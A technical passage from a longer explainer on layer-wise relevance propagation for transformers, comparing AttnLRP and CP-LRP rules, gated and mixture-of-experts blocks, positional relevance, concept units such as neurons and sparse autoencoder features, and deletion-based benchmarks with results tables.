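The SiLU branch gates the other branch, and each product of the two is an MLP neuron. Suppose the gate is 0.5 and the other branch is 4, so the neuron's activation is 2, and suppose its relevance is also 2. AttnLRP passes a relevance of 1 down each branch. Ali and colleagues did not discuss gates, but Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to them by likewise treating the gate as a constant. All the relevance then goes to the other branch, and the explanation leaves out whatever determined the gate's value.

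The choice affects which earlier neurons and input tokens receive relevance when a user traces the neuron back. It does not affect the neuron's own relevance, which comes from the layers above.

Mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral 8x7b contain several alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a small router that chooses among them for each token. The router computes a score for every expert, keeps the highest few, turns them into weights with a softmax, and adds up the chosen experts' outputs in those proportions:

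Σᵢ Softmax(TopK(W_g x))ᵢ · FFNᵢ(x)

W_g contains the router's learned weights and FFNᵢ is expert i. The formula has the same form as an attention head's, with experts in place of tokens. If the router gives two experts scores of 2 and 0, and their outputs for some entry are 1 and −1, the table above applies unchanged. CP-LRP explains what the chosen experts computed. AttnLRP also sends some relevance to the parts of the token's vector that led the router to choose them, although, as in attention, it sends very little there if the router strongly prefers one expert.

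### The γ-rule in vision transformers

Achtibat and colleagues found the ε-rule clean enough for every linear layer in language models, but it produced noisy heatmaps in vision transformers. They suspect that text is more robust because it consists of discrete tokens, though they did not test this.

Their remedy is the γ-rule in the layers outside attention. If zᵢⱼ is what input i contributes to output zⱼ, and zⱼ is positive, the input's share is

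(zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γ Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺)

where the plus sign means that negative numbers count as zero. (If zⱼ is negative, the rule boosts the negative contributions instead.) Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −2, and the output has a relevance of 1:

| γ | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ε-rule) | 3 | −2 |
| 0.05 | 2.74 | −1.74 |
| 0.25 | 2.14 | −1.14 |
| infinite (z⁺-rule) | 1 | 0 |

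A larger γ reduces noise by shrinking the pairs of large numbers that nearly cancel, but it also gives less weight to evidence against the prediction.

To choose γ, Achtibat and colleagues searched over combinations of rules and kept the one that did best in tests where they removed parts of the image. For all three vision transformers they tried, this combination used γ = 0.25 for the convolution that reads in the image patches, γ = 0.05 for the linear layers outside attention, and the ε-rule for the linear layers inside it. They warn that other models may need different values. The tutorial for their software, LXT's *Quickstart*, suggests the simpler procedure of computing heatmaps for 15 combinations and judging them by eye. This is risky because a heatmap that neatly covers the object looks convincing even if the model didn't rely on the whole object.

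### The dispute over the softmax

Treating attention weights as constants has practical advantages. CP-LRP is stable, conserves relevance, and needs only a few detach commands. In the worked example, it distributes the whole 0.762 over the two values.

CP-LRP cannot explain why the head attended to the first token. A neuron may affect a prediction only by influencing attention, for example by marking a word as the subject of the sentence so that a later head attends to it. If nothing else in the model uses that mark, CP-LRP gives the neuron zero relevance, however much the prediction depends on it. This is a serious gap in a method meant to divide a prediction among hidden units. CP-LRP also cannot be used to analyze the query and key layers. On the Mount Everest passage described earlier, AttnLRP gave the most relevance to the correct answer in the text, while CP-LRP concentrated relevance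 on the start-of-sequence token. That is only one passage, though, and a model may actually use such a token.

AttnLRP closes the gap, but it splits relevance equally between the attention weights and the values. Only half therefore passes through the values, and the softmax may return little of the other half. Relevance that bypasses the block through the residual connection is not reduced in this way. As a result, a neuron that acts through attention can receive as little as half the relevance of an equally influential neuron that acts through the residual stream.

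The softmax rule's relevances also change when the same number is added to all of a token's attention scores, even though the attention weights stay the same. If the scores in the worked example were 12 and 10 instead of 2 and 0, the formula would give them relevances of 1.26 and −1.05 instead of 0.21 and 0. The total is still 0.21, so the query's overall relevance does not change, but the split between the two keys does. The relevances of individual keys are therefore less reliable than the total for a head.

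*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) raises a related objection, that the equal split makes relevance depend on how a program groups its multiplications. The product 2 · 3 · 4 = 24 can be computed as (2 · 3) · 4 or as 2 · (3 · 4). Halving the relevance at each multiplication gives 2, 3 and 4 relevances of 6, 6 and 12 in the first case and 12, 6 and 6 in the second. Treating the product as one operation with three factors would give each factor 8. The output and the gradients are identical in all three cases.

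You et al. confirmed the effect in a small network that reads handwritten digits and has no softmax in its attention. Without the softmax, the program can multiply queries and keys first, or keys and values first, and the two orders led to different explanations. In ordinary attention, the softmax sits between the two products and fixes their order, so the objection matters less in practice. LRP also depended on implementation details long before AttnLRP.

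They see two further errors in the softmax step. They argue that when all the scores are equal, the attention weights reflect a default rather than evidence in the input, yet LRP spreads relevance evenly over the inputs. This criticism does not fit AttnLRP's softmax rule very well, since a score of zero receives exactly zero relevance, though the values still receive relevance by default under both methods. Their second point is stronger. The rule relies on the slope of the softmax at the current scores, but removing a token changes its score by a large amount, and the softmax is far from linear over that range. This may partly explain why CP-LRP agreed better than AttnLRP with the effect of deleting single words in their experiments.

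For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues get the best results by combining the softmax rule with the z⁺-rule, which takes more computation. When speed matters, they recommend stopping relevance at the softmax, as CP-LRP does, and keeping the AttnLRP rules for the rest of the model, because the loss in accuracy is minimal for standard designs. In language models, the better choice seems to vary. Arras and colleagues found that AttnLRP did better on BERT and Llama models and CP-LRP did better on GPT-2, but they could not explain why. Regardless of these scores, there is a reason to prefer AttnLRP for finding which hidden units matter, since CP-LRP ignores their effect on the attention weights.

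### Computing relevance with a modified gradient

The first version of LXT, the software library that accompanies AttnLRP, calculated relevance explicitly. It replaced operations with custom versions that gave the same result in the forward pass but returned relevance instead of gradients in the backward pass. A programmer had to find and replace every operation whose gradient differs from its LRP rule, including the additions in the residual connections.

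Arras and colleagues showed that LRP relevance can be computed with a few changes to the ordinary gradient. Under the ε-rule, each linear layer divides the incoming relevance by its output, then multiplies by its weights and its input. When one layer feeds directly into another, the upper layer multiplies by the same values that the lower layer divides by. These steps cancel, leaving only the weights, which are the ordinary gradient of a linear layer. The activations therefore need to be multiplied in only once, at the end.

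The numbers do not cancel at an activation function, because its output differs from its input. LXT's *How does the Input∗Gradient Framework work?* derives the correction for the SiLU. For an input of 2, the SiLU outputs 1.762 and has a derivative of 1.091. The modified backward pass replaces this derivative with the ratio of output to input, 1.762 / 2 = 0.881. Multiplying the ratio by the input gives 1.762, so the function passes on exactly the relevance it received.

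For products, Arras and colleagues split the result into two equal halves and detach one of them. The forward pass still returns the full product, but the gradient is halved. The complete list of changes is short:

| Operation | Gradient under CP-LRP | Gradient under AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layers and sums | ordinary | ordinary |
| Activation functions | output divided by input | output divided by input |
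| Normalisation | divisor held constant | divisor held constant |
| Attention weights × values | weights held constant | halved for both |
| Softmax in attention | none | ordinary |
| Queries × keys | none | halved for both |
| Gate × other branch | gate held constant | halved for both |

This version ran AttnLRP 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the explicit one on BERT, and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the same technique outside language. It computes relevance in forecasting models and averages its absolute value over many samples to score each input variable. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to score the tokens in models that handle several kinds of input.

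One backward pass is enough to compute the relevance of every hidden unit, which is the unit's activation multiplied by its modified gradient. The LXT tutorial *Latent Feature Attribution* computes this relevance in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B for the text "I have 5 cats and 3 dogs. My cats love to play with my", which the model continues with "dogs". In the early layers, the relevance lies on the marker that opens the text, on "cats", on "dogs" and most of all on the final "my", where the model assembles its prediction. In the later layers, almost all of it lies on the final token. The opening marker has negative relevance, and the tutorial suggests that the model may use that position as a scratch pad. The plot rescales each layer to its own maximum, so it shows how relevance moves between tokens but not whether the total stays the same.

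LRP takes modest computing time because it needs only one forward and one backward pass, while methods that hide one token at a time need a forward pass for each token. Memory is the main limitation, because the backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of these activations and recomputes the others with a second forward pass, so that memory grows with the square root of the number of layers. Even so, Achtibat and colleagues could not run LRP on the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 with a text of 4,096 tokens on a machine with four 40-gigabyte graphics cards, although hiding tokens one at a time did fit in memory.

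Most of GPT-2's output scores are negative, which can flip the sign of the whole heatmap, especially for short texts. The LXT tutorial recommends starting the backward pass with 1 for the chosen token and −1/N for each of the others, where N is the number of possible tokens. The heatmap then shows what made the chosen token score higher than the average alternative. LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* warns that relevance is skewed toward the first token in Qwen 3, a family of Chinese open models. The page also describes LRP as patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

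### Relevance for token positions

Attention on its own ignores word order, so transformers need a positional encoding. Some models add a position vector to each token's vector at the input. Many newer language models, including Llama and Qwen, use rotary encoding, which rotates every query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. The attention score between two tokens then reflects how far apart they are.

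In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier LRP methods never assign relevance to positions. If a model picks a word because it comes first in the sentence, a heatmap over the tokens cannot show that. They redefine the input as token-position pairs and add a separate recipient for positional relevance in every layer that uses a rotary encoding.

When the model adds position vectors at the input, the extension is simple. The first block receives the sum of a token entry E and a position entry P, and the ε-rule gives the position

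R(P) = P / (P + E + ε) · R(P + E)

If the token embedding E is 3, the position embedding P is 1 and their sum has a relevance of 4, the token gets 3 and the position gets 1. A method that keeps only the token's part loses the other 1, so the input scores no longer add up to the output. The same split applies to position vectors made from fixed sine and cosine waves, because the method treats them as a table of numbers and does not have to propagate relevance through the sine and cosine functions.

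Rotary encoding represents position as a rotation matrix that multiplies the query or key. Bakish and colleagues apply AttnLRP's rule for products, so the rotation gets half of the rotated query's relevance and half of the rotated key's. This requires relevance to reach the queries and keys. Under CP-LRP none does, so rotary positions would always get zero.

The equal split is harder to defend here than in attention. When angles are proportional to position, a token at position zero is not rotated, so its query and key are unchanged, yet the rule still gives half of their relevance to the rotation. The size of a positional score is therefore a poor measure of how much the position mattered. Bakish and colleagues also keep only positive relevance when they sum the layers to produce a heatmap. They prove that their rules conserve relevance, but the heatmap does not, and it cannot show a position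 that counted against the prediction.

### DynamicLRP

LXT needs a separate adaptation for each family of models, and new designs appear constantly. Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias (2025) avoid this in *Always Keep Your Promises* with DynamicLRP, a method that defines LRP rules for 47 elementary operations, such as additions and matrix products. Software such as PyTorch records every elementary operation of a forward pass in a graph, then follows the graph backward to compute gradients. DynamicLRP follows the same graph to pass back relevance.

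The main obstacle is that PyTorch does not store the values of a and b when it computes a + b, because the gradient is 1 for both terms. LRP needs these values to divide the relevance between the terms. In this case, DynamicLRP creates what Lee and colleagues call a promise. It postpones the division, continues backward until it finds an activation that PyTorch did store, and recomputes a and b from there. It then divides the relevance and applies the rules for all the operations it passed along the way.

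Residual connections complicate DynamicLRP's search. The shortcut and the block both lead back to the same point in the stream, so the algorithm can be waiting on one path for a value that it can only find on the other. It then suspends its usual order and searches ahead. Computing time still grows with the size of the graph as it does in an ordinary backward pass. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP processed 9.7 images per second, compared with 6.0 for AttnLRP's own software, but it needed 1.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 0.96.

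The rules covered 99.99% of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including speech recognisers and Mamba, a language model without attention. Nearly every operation therefore has a rule, but the rule may not be a good one, and the method still needs tuning. For the vision transformer, Lee and colleagues skipped the softmax and set γ to 130 in the convolution and 0.001 in the linear layers, whereas Achtibat and colleagues had chosen 0.25 and 0.05 for the same architecture.

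Unlike AttnLRP, DynamicLRP divides relevance at an addition by absolute size, so in a sum a + b, the term a receives the fraction |a| / (|a| + |b|) of the relevance. A block that lowered a residual sum can then get positive relevance, as with Chefer and colleagues' rescaling. The ε-rule passes this relevance on to the block's neurons, so a neuron that pushed the sum down appears to have supported the prediction.

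## What counts as a concept in a transformer, and how relevance is conditioned on it

AttnLRP's rules assign relevance to every number inside a transformer, but a single number is not always a concept. To use CRP, researchers must choose which numbers, or combinations of numbers, to treat as concepts. The main candidates are MLP neurons, attention heads, directions in the residual stream, sparse autoencoder features and learned subspaces.

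The convolutional channel had three convenient properties. The architecture itself separates one channel from the next, so the channels form a natural axis. A channel often responds to one recognisable thing. And the relevances of all the channels in a layer add up to the layer's total, apart from any relevance that bypasses the layer. No candidate in a transformer has all three:

| Unit | Natural axis | Responds to one thing | Relevances add up exactly |
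|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neuron | yes | often not | yes |
| Attention head | yes | often one relation between tokens | yes |
| Residual-stream direction | no | depends on the direction | yes, for a full set of perpendicular directions |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | only within the autoencoder | usually more than a neuron | only with an error term |
| Learned subspace | no | depends on the training data | yes |

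### Neurons and heads

MLP neurons are natural axes because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately, so mixing them before it is applied changes what the model computes. For example, a ReLU turns the values 2 and −2 into 2 and 0. If the model stored their sum and difference, 0 and 4, the ReLU would leave both unchanged, and decoding them would give back 2 and −2.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, attribute this to superposition, in which a model encodes a vast number of concepts as combinations of neurons. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4 described each neuron of GPT-2 XL from text that activated it, then tried to predict the neuron's activations from the description. On a scale from 0 to 1, only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored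 at least 0.8. The rest do not necessarily all have several meanings, since a low score may also mean that GPT-4 described or simulated the neuron badly. *NeuronScope* (2026) examined one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B more closely and found that the pieces of text that activated it fell into several well-separated groups.

Attention heads are also separate by design. A head outputs a vector for each token, and the head's relevance is the sum of the relevance of all entries in these vectors. Many heads have a recognisable function, such as attending to the previous word, but this is a relation between tokens, not a topic. A head that copies an earlier word can copy "ice" in one sentence and "sugar" in the next, so we can learn little from its relevance about which concept the model used for its prediction.

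### Directions in the residual stream

The residual stream has almost no natural axes. Blocks read from it through weight matrices and write to it by addition, so rotating every vector in the stream and adjusting the weights to compensate would leave the predictions unchanged. With RMSNorm, this works exactly once its learned factors are merged into the neighbouring weights. Layer normalisation singles out one direction because it subtracts the mean. There is therefore no more reason to treat a single entry of the stream as a concept than any other direction.

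LRP can still assign relevance to a direction. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, insert a virtual layer that rotates the activations into new directions and immediately rotates them back. This does not change the network's output, but it gives the backward pass a place to stop. If a is the activation vector, c contains each entry's relevance divided by its activation, and the columns of Uₖ span subspace k, then the subspace's relevance is

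Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa) · (Uₖᵀc)

A subspace can have one dimension or many. If the subspaces are perpendicular and together cover the whole space, their relevances add up to the layer's total.

The individual shares depend heavily on the choice of directions. If a = (3, 1) and c = (1, 2), the two entries have relevances of 3 and 2, while the two diagonal directions have relevances of 6 and −1. Both pairs add up to 5, so choosing between them requires a criterion other than the arithmetic.

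### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder picks them by learning. It is a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ + b + error

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, aᵢ is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant vector. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) uses a dictionary of 30,000 directions, at most 64 of which are active at once. Because the dictionary can have many more directions than the vector has dimensions, it can include separate directions for concepts that share neurons.

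The relevance of feature i is aᵢ(vᵢ · c), by the same reasoning as for any other direction. The features do not account for all of the layer's relevance, because the constant and the error also receive some. The error can be large. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), autoencoders for a language model's residual stream left 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22. The error's share of the relevance may be higher or lower than its share of the variance. Adding the error back into the forward pass, as that study does, restores the original activations, but part of the prediction then comes from a unit that nobody can interpret.

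There is also a trade-off between accurate reconstruction and clear features. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on DINOv2, a vision transformer, and scored each unit by how similar the images that most activated it were. The original units scored 36. One autoencoder design reproduced 99.97% of the variance, but its features scored only 23. The most coherent design scored 57 and reproduced 90% of the variance. Features also vary between training runs. Even in a design intended to be stable, features were on average 87% similar across three runs on the same data. Feldhus and Kopf add that sparse autoencoders have done worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a given concept in the activations.

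The MLP neuron is the most practical starting point for CRP because computing its relevance requires no auxiliary network and leaves no unexplained remainder within the MLP block. However, what a neuron represents may be unclear.

### Masking the relevance of a neuron

CRP's mask works in a transformer much as it does in a convolutional network. When the backward pass reaches the chosen MLP layer, every neuron has a relevance at every token. The user keeps the chosen neuron's relevance, sets the rest to zero and continues the pass to the input. Adding up the relevance entries in each token's vector there gives one score per token.

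Conditioning relevance on a neuron also requires zeroing the relevance that bypasses the block through the residual connection. Suppose 7 of 10 units of relevance bypass the block and 3 enter it, with 1.2 of those reaching the chosen neuron. Masking only the other neurons would produce a map that sums to 8.2, including 7 units unrelated to the chosen neuron.

The user can keep the neuron's relevance at one token or at all tokens. Keeping it at all tokens is the closest match to selecting a whole channel. *CRANE* (2026), a study of language-specific neurons, similarly computes relevance at each token and then combines the scores into one value per neuron. If the neuron supports the prediction at one token and opposes it at another, the scores can cancel in a plain sum.

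A token's position is also less informative than a position in an image. A convolutional unit responds to a limited area around its position, whereas attention can bring information to a token from anywhere earlier in the text. In the last block of a language model, only the neurons at the final token can receive relevance, since the model computes the next-token score from that token alone. Such a neuron may be responding to a word hundreds of tokens back, and the conditional map is needed to identify that word.

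### What the map loses on the way down

In a convolutional network, a conditional map sums to the concept's share of the prediction, apart from what the layers' biases absorb. This does not hold under AttnLRP, because the softmax's constant term absorbs relevance in every attention head that the backward pass goes through.

The worked example in the previous section shows how much can disappear. There the head had scores of 2 and 0, and the constant absorbed 22% of the relevance. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 10, and all of it passes back through this head:

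| Destination | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Values | 5.00 |
| Queries and keys | 2.76 |
| Constant in the softmax | 2.24 |

The conditional map over the input tokens would sum to at most 7.76. If all the remaining relevance went through a second head of the same kind, about 6 would be left.

Another neuron with a relevance of 10 might depend only on its own token's vector and not on attention. Its map would keep the full 10, so a user who compared the sums of the two maps would wrongly conclude that this neuron mattered more. Users can avoid this error by reading each neuron's relevance at the neuron itself, before the backward pass continues, and using the map only to see where the contribution came from.

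Under CP-LRP, which sends nothing through the softmax, the map keeps the neuron's full relevance except for what biases absorb.

Under both methods, the backward rules are linear in the incoming relevance, so doubling a neuron's relevance doubles its map, and the maps for separate neurons can be added. The maps for all the neurons in a layer, plus the map for the relevance that passes through the shortcut, add up to the ordinary heatmap.

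### What AttnLRP took over from CRP

The AttnLRP paper uses only part of this method. Achtibat and colleagues rank MLP neurons by their relevance to a prediction, as CRP ranks channels. To find out what a neuron encodes, they collect the texts that activate it most (activation maximisation) instead of using the relevance maximisation they had proposed for CRP. They then run AttnLRP on these texts, starting from the neuron's activation rather than the model's output.

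Relevance maximisation is harder to define for a language model than for an image classifier. A classifier has a fixed list of classes, and a user can compare a channel's relevance to "dog" across thousands of images. A language model makes a prediction at every position, with tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so the user would first have to choose which predictions to rank. Ranking texts by activation avoids this choice, but the texts that activate a neuron most may show a meaning that played no part in the prediction under study, especially if the neuron has several meanings. CRP was meant to remove this problem.

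For one neuron at one token of the same text, explaining the neuron's activation and conditioning on the neuron produce maps that differ only by a constant factor, because the rules are linear. If the neuron has an activation of 4 and a relevance of −2, the conditional map is the activation map multiplied by −0.5.

The difference matters when the neuron is active at several tokens. Suppose its activation is 4 at two tokens, but its relevance is 3 at the first and 0 at the second. A map of its total activation shows what made the neuron fire, so it weights both tokens equally. The conditional map gives the second token no weight because it shows only which parts of the text affected the prediction through the neuron.

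### Projecting a neuron onto the vocabulary

In a language model, an MLP neuron's output weights provide information about the neuron that image classifiers mostly lack. When the neuron is active, the MLP block multiplies these weights, which are a row of the second MLP layer, by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the residual stream. The model's final layer converts vectors from the same stream into next-token scores, so multiplying the neuron's row directly by this layer gives a number for every token in the vocabulary. A high number means the neuron tends to promote that token, and a negative number means it tends to suppress it.

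Reference samples show what makes a neuron fire, and the projection suggests what the neuron does when it fires. These can differ; for example, a neuron might fire on the word "New" in addresses and promote "York". The projection needs no dataset or forward pass, so a researcher can compute it for every neuron in a model. Achtibat and colleagues combine both methods in their analysis of Phi-1.5, a small language model. Feldhus and Kopf describe MAPS, an extension to attention heads that projects a head's weight matrices onto the vocabulary to obtain a table of input and output tokens. The table can show, for example, how strongly a head maps countries to their capitals.

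In the last block, a neuron's projection is in effect its relevance per unit of activation. Suppose a neuron's projection is 2 for "snow" and −1.5 for "sand", its activation is 3, and the final normalisation divides by 4. Ignoring the normalisation's other steps, the neuron's relevance is 3 · 2 / 4 = 1.5 for "snow" and −1.125 for "sand".

In earlier blocks, a neuron's projection onto the vocabulary differs from its full effect on the output, because the projection leaves out later blocks, which read what the neuron wrote and can amplify, cancel or transform it. The neuron also promotes the tokens at the top of its list only when its activation is positive. In models with gated MLP blocks, the activation can be strongly negative, and the neuron then suppresses those tokens.

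Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues examined the limits of the projection in CLIP, a family of models that score how well an image matches a text. They compared projecting a sparse autoencoder feature onto the text, a technique known as the logit lens, with multiplying its activation by the gradient. They found that activation × gradient is approximately proportional to

activation · (projection − match · overlap)

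where "match" is the score the image already has, and "overlap" measures how closely the feature's direction agrees with the image's whole vector. If the match is 0.25, a feature with a projection of 0.30 and an overlap of 0.8 gets 0.10 in brackets. A feature with a projection of only 0.20 and an overlap of 0.1 gets 0.175, so at equal activation and length the ranking reverses. The first feature adds little because the image's vector already points that way.

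They also switched features off in order of importance and tracked the model's output. A smaller area under the resulting curve means a better ranking. The area was about 20 for the projection alone, about 17 for activation × gradient and over 25 for a random order. The projection is therefore informative, but it cannot replace a score computed for the specific prediction.

### Splitting a neuron by what feeds it

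A neuron with several meanings remains hard to read even with both reference samples and a projection. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) split such neurons by examining the layer below. They assume that each meaning reaches the neuron through a different circuit, or set of lower-level units. If a neuron responds to both dogs and mazes, dog pictures should activate it through units for fur, and maze pictures through units for lines.

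For each neuron, the method takes the 100 images that activate it most. For each image, it uses gradient × activation to calculate how much each unit in the layer below contributed to the neuron's activation. k-means clustering then sorts the resulting lists of contributions, one per image, into two groups, and each group becomes a "virtual neuron". A new image belongs to the virtual neuron whose average list is closest to its own.

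Grouping images by the contributions to a neuron split one ResNet neuron's images cleanly into lipstick and boars. The groups were also more coherent than those from an older method that clusters images by all the activations in the neuron's layer. The contributions are specific to the neuron's task, whereas the activations reflect everything in a picture. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, clustering by activations separated images that differed only in irrelevant objects such as boats and aeroplanes.

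*PURE* tests its method only on the second-to-last layer of three ResNets, not on transformers. It sets the number of groups by hand, although the results were similar with three to five. K-means will divide a neuron in two even if the neuron has only one meaning. The paper measures coherence by CLIP image similarity, not human judgments.

For CRP, *PURE* improves a neuron's label but doesn't change its relevance or conditional map, because it assigns the whole neuron to one meaning for each image. The neuron would still get only one label for an image that contains both a dog and a maze.

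*DUNE* extends the idea to transformers and splits the neuron itself. In a linear layer, an input's contribution is its value times its weight, so no approximation is needed. The method clusters these contributions with an algorithm that determines the number of groups, then creates one subunit per group. Each incoming weight goes to the subunit or subunits that clearly rely on it most. If none stand out, all the subunits share the weight equally. The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so their outputs add up to the original unit's output on every input.

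Bağcı and colleagues report a coherence score of 65 on DINOv2, higher than for any of the autoencoders they tested, with no loss of classification accuracy. Their main test splits the 768 outputs of a layer with 3,072 inputs. These dimensions match the second MLP layer in a vision transformer of this size, so the units they split are entries of the block's output, not MLP neurons. They also run tests on language but leave attention heads to future work.

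Because the subunits sum to the unit's output, LRP's basic rule can divide the unit's relevance among them exactly. For example, if subunits of 5 and −2 produce an output of 3, and the unit's relevance is 3, the subunits receive relevance of 5 and −2. A conditional map could then follow a single meaning of the unit. But subunits often have negative values, so their shares can become very large when the subunits nearly cancel, as at residual connections.

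### Learning subspaces from relevance

Relevant subspace analysis uses directions or subspaces as its units instead of neurons. Chormai and colleagues search for the ones that matter to the prediction, using the formula for Rₖ given earlier. They have two versions of the method.

Principal relevant component analysis finds the subspace with the highest average relevance. This subspace is spanned by the eigenvectors of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ with the largest eigenvalues, so a direction has to be both active and important to the output. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, even if that variation doesn't affect the output.

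Disentangled relevant subspace analysis divides the whole space into several subspaces, one for each part of the network's strategy. It favours subspaces that receive very high relevance on some images, and it balances total relevance across subspaces so that no single subspace receives it all. For the class "basketball" in VGG-16, four subspaces corresponded to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

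To compare methods, Chormai and colleagues removed patches of the image in the order given by the resulting heatmaps. Lower scores mean that the network's output fell faster:

| Heatmap based on | Score on VGG-16 |
|---|---|
| The whole layer | 5.97 |
| The single most relevant channel, as in CRP | 7.67 |
| One direction from ordinary principal component analysis | 7.92 |
| One direction from the relevance version | 5.36 |

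A single learned direction thus captured the network's strategy for a class much better than a single channel, which suggests that the channel is not the ideal unit even in convolutional networks. The direction also did better than the whole layer, perhaps because it filters out signals against the class. In the separate test with four subspaces, the relevance-based division scored 2.81 and a random one scored 4.07.

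However, maximising relevance can favour a direction partly because it leaves negative relevance in the remainder. In the two-number example above, the most relevant direction gets about 6.04, more than the total of 5, so the perpendicular direction gets −1.04.

All of these tests used convolutional networks (VGG-16, NFNet and ResNet-18), not transformers. The formula also works for transformers, because AttnLRP's modified gradient supplies c. The training procedure is harder to transfer, because it learns separate subspaces for each class from 10,000 activation vectors per class, and a language model has no short list of classes. The subspaces must also be perpendicular, so a layer with 4,000 dimensions can hold at most 4,000 of them. If superposition is common, that is too few for all the concepts, whereas a sparse autoencoder has no such limit.

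### Comparing units in different layers

Ranking all the neurons in a model requires comparing early and late blocks, which can receive different shares of the relevance. Suppose 30% of the total enters a late block but only 15% enters an early one, because more relevance bypasses the early block through the shortcut connection. A neuron that receives half of its block's relevance then has 15% of the total if it is in the late block and 7.5% if it is in the early one. Rescaling each block by its own maximum or total would make the two neurons look equally relevant.

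The Normalized Relevance Measure of Xiong and colleagues keeps all relevance scores on one scale. When a connection skips layers, the method copies the connection's values into each layer in between, so every path crosses every layer. A transformer's residual connection would become a set of such copies, and the two neurons would keep their shares of 15% and 7.5%.

Shares from different layers cannot simply be added, because the same relevance may pass through both neurons. The measure therefore also defines a joint relevance for paths that run through both, and a conditional relevance modelled on conditional probability:

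R(A | B) = R(A, B) / R(B)

Suppose neuron A in an early block and neuron B in a later one each have 20% of the relevance, and 15% passes through both. Then 75% of B's relevance goes back through A, and together they account for 25% of the total, not 40%, the sum of their shares. CRP can compute the 15% by propagating only B's relevance back from its layer and measuring how much reaches A.

Xiong and colleagues demonstrated the measure on VGG-16, not on a transformer. The measure also depends on conservation of relevance, so under AttnLRP the softmax constants would have to count as places where paths can end. Otherwise the total relevance would shrink from block to block, and early neurons would look less important than they are.

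## Tests that remove parts of the input

If a relevance map is right, deleting the tokens or pixels it ranks highest should change the model's output more than deleting those it ranks lowest. The main evidence for AttnLRP comes from tests built on this idea.

### The area between two curves

The test runs twice on each example. In one run, a program deletes the most relevant token or pixel, records the model's score for its original prediction, deletes the next most relevant one, and continues until nothing is left. In the other run, it starts with the least relevant. A good ranking makes the score collapse early in the first case and hold up for a long time in the second. Achtibat and colleagues average the score f over the N steps of each run and take the difference:

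ΔA = (1/N) Σₖ f(least relevant first, k deletions) − (1/N) Σₖ f(most relevant first, k deletions)

Suppose a model adds up contributions of 5, 2, 1 and 0 from four words, for a score of 8. Deleting the words in that order gives scores of 8, 3, 1 and 0 before each successive deletion, which average 3. The reverse order gives 8, 8, 7 and 5, which average 7, so the area between the curves is 7 − 3 = 4. A ranking that swaps the most important word with the irrelevant one gives 3.25 − 6.75 = −3.5. Random rankings give about zero on average. The area is measured in units of the model's raw output score, so areas from different models are not comparable.

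Older versions of the test used only one curve. This is risky because deleting any words can turn the input into nonsense, which can itself lower the model's confidence. Both curves include this effect, so subtracting one from the other removes some of it.

The result also depends on how a test removes parts of the input. Achtibat and colleagues set pixels to zero in images and a token's whole embedding vector to zero in text. Ali and colleagues replace words with an unknown-word token, and You and colleagues hide tokens from the attention heads.

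### AttnLRP's 2024 benchmark

Achtibat and colleagues ran the test on 3,200 ImageNet images with ViT-B-16, a mid-sized vision transformer, and on 4,000 texts with LLaMA 2-7b. The language model predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles and classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers trained a new final layer for the review task.

The researchers tested Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL, a Google model with separate parts for reading and writing, without deleting any of the input. The models answered questions from SQuAD v2, a dataset in which the answer usually appears in an accompanying passage. For correctly answered questions, the researchers measured how often the most relevant token was part of the answer (top-1 accuracy) and how well the tokens with positive relevance overlapped with the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. This test assumes that the model relies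 only on the words of the answer, which the researchers concede is not entirely accurate.

The table gives the area between the curves for the first three columns and top-1 accuracy for the last two, with the overlap in brackets:

| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.08) |
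| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 (0.35) | 0.60 (0.39) |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 (0.44) | 0.10 (0.16) |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 (0.83) | 0.88 (0.80) |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |

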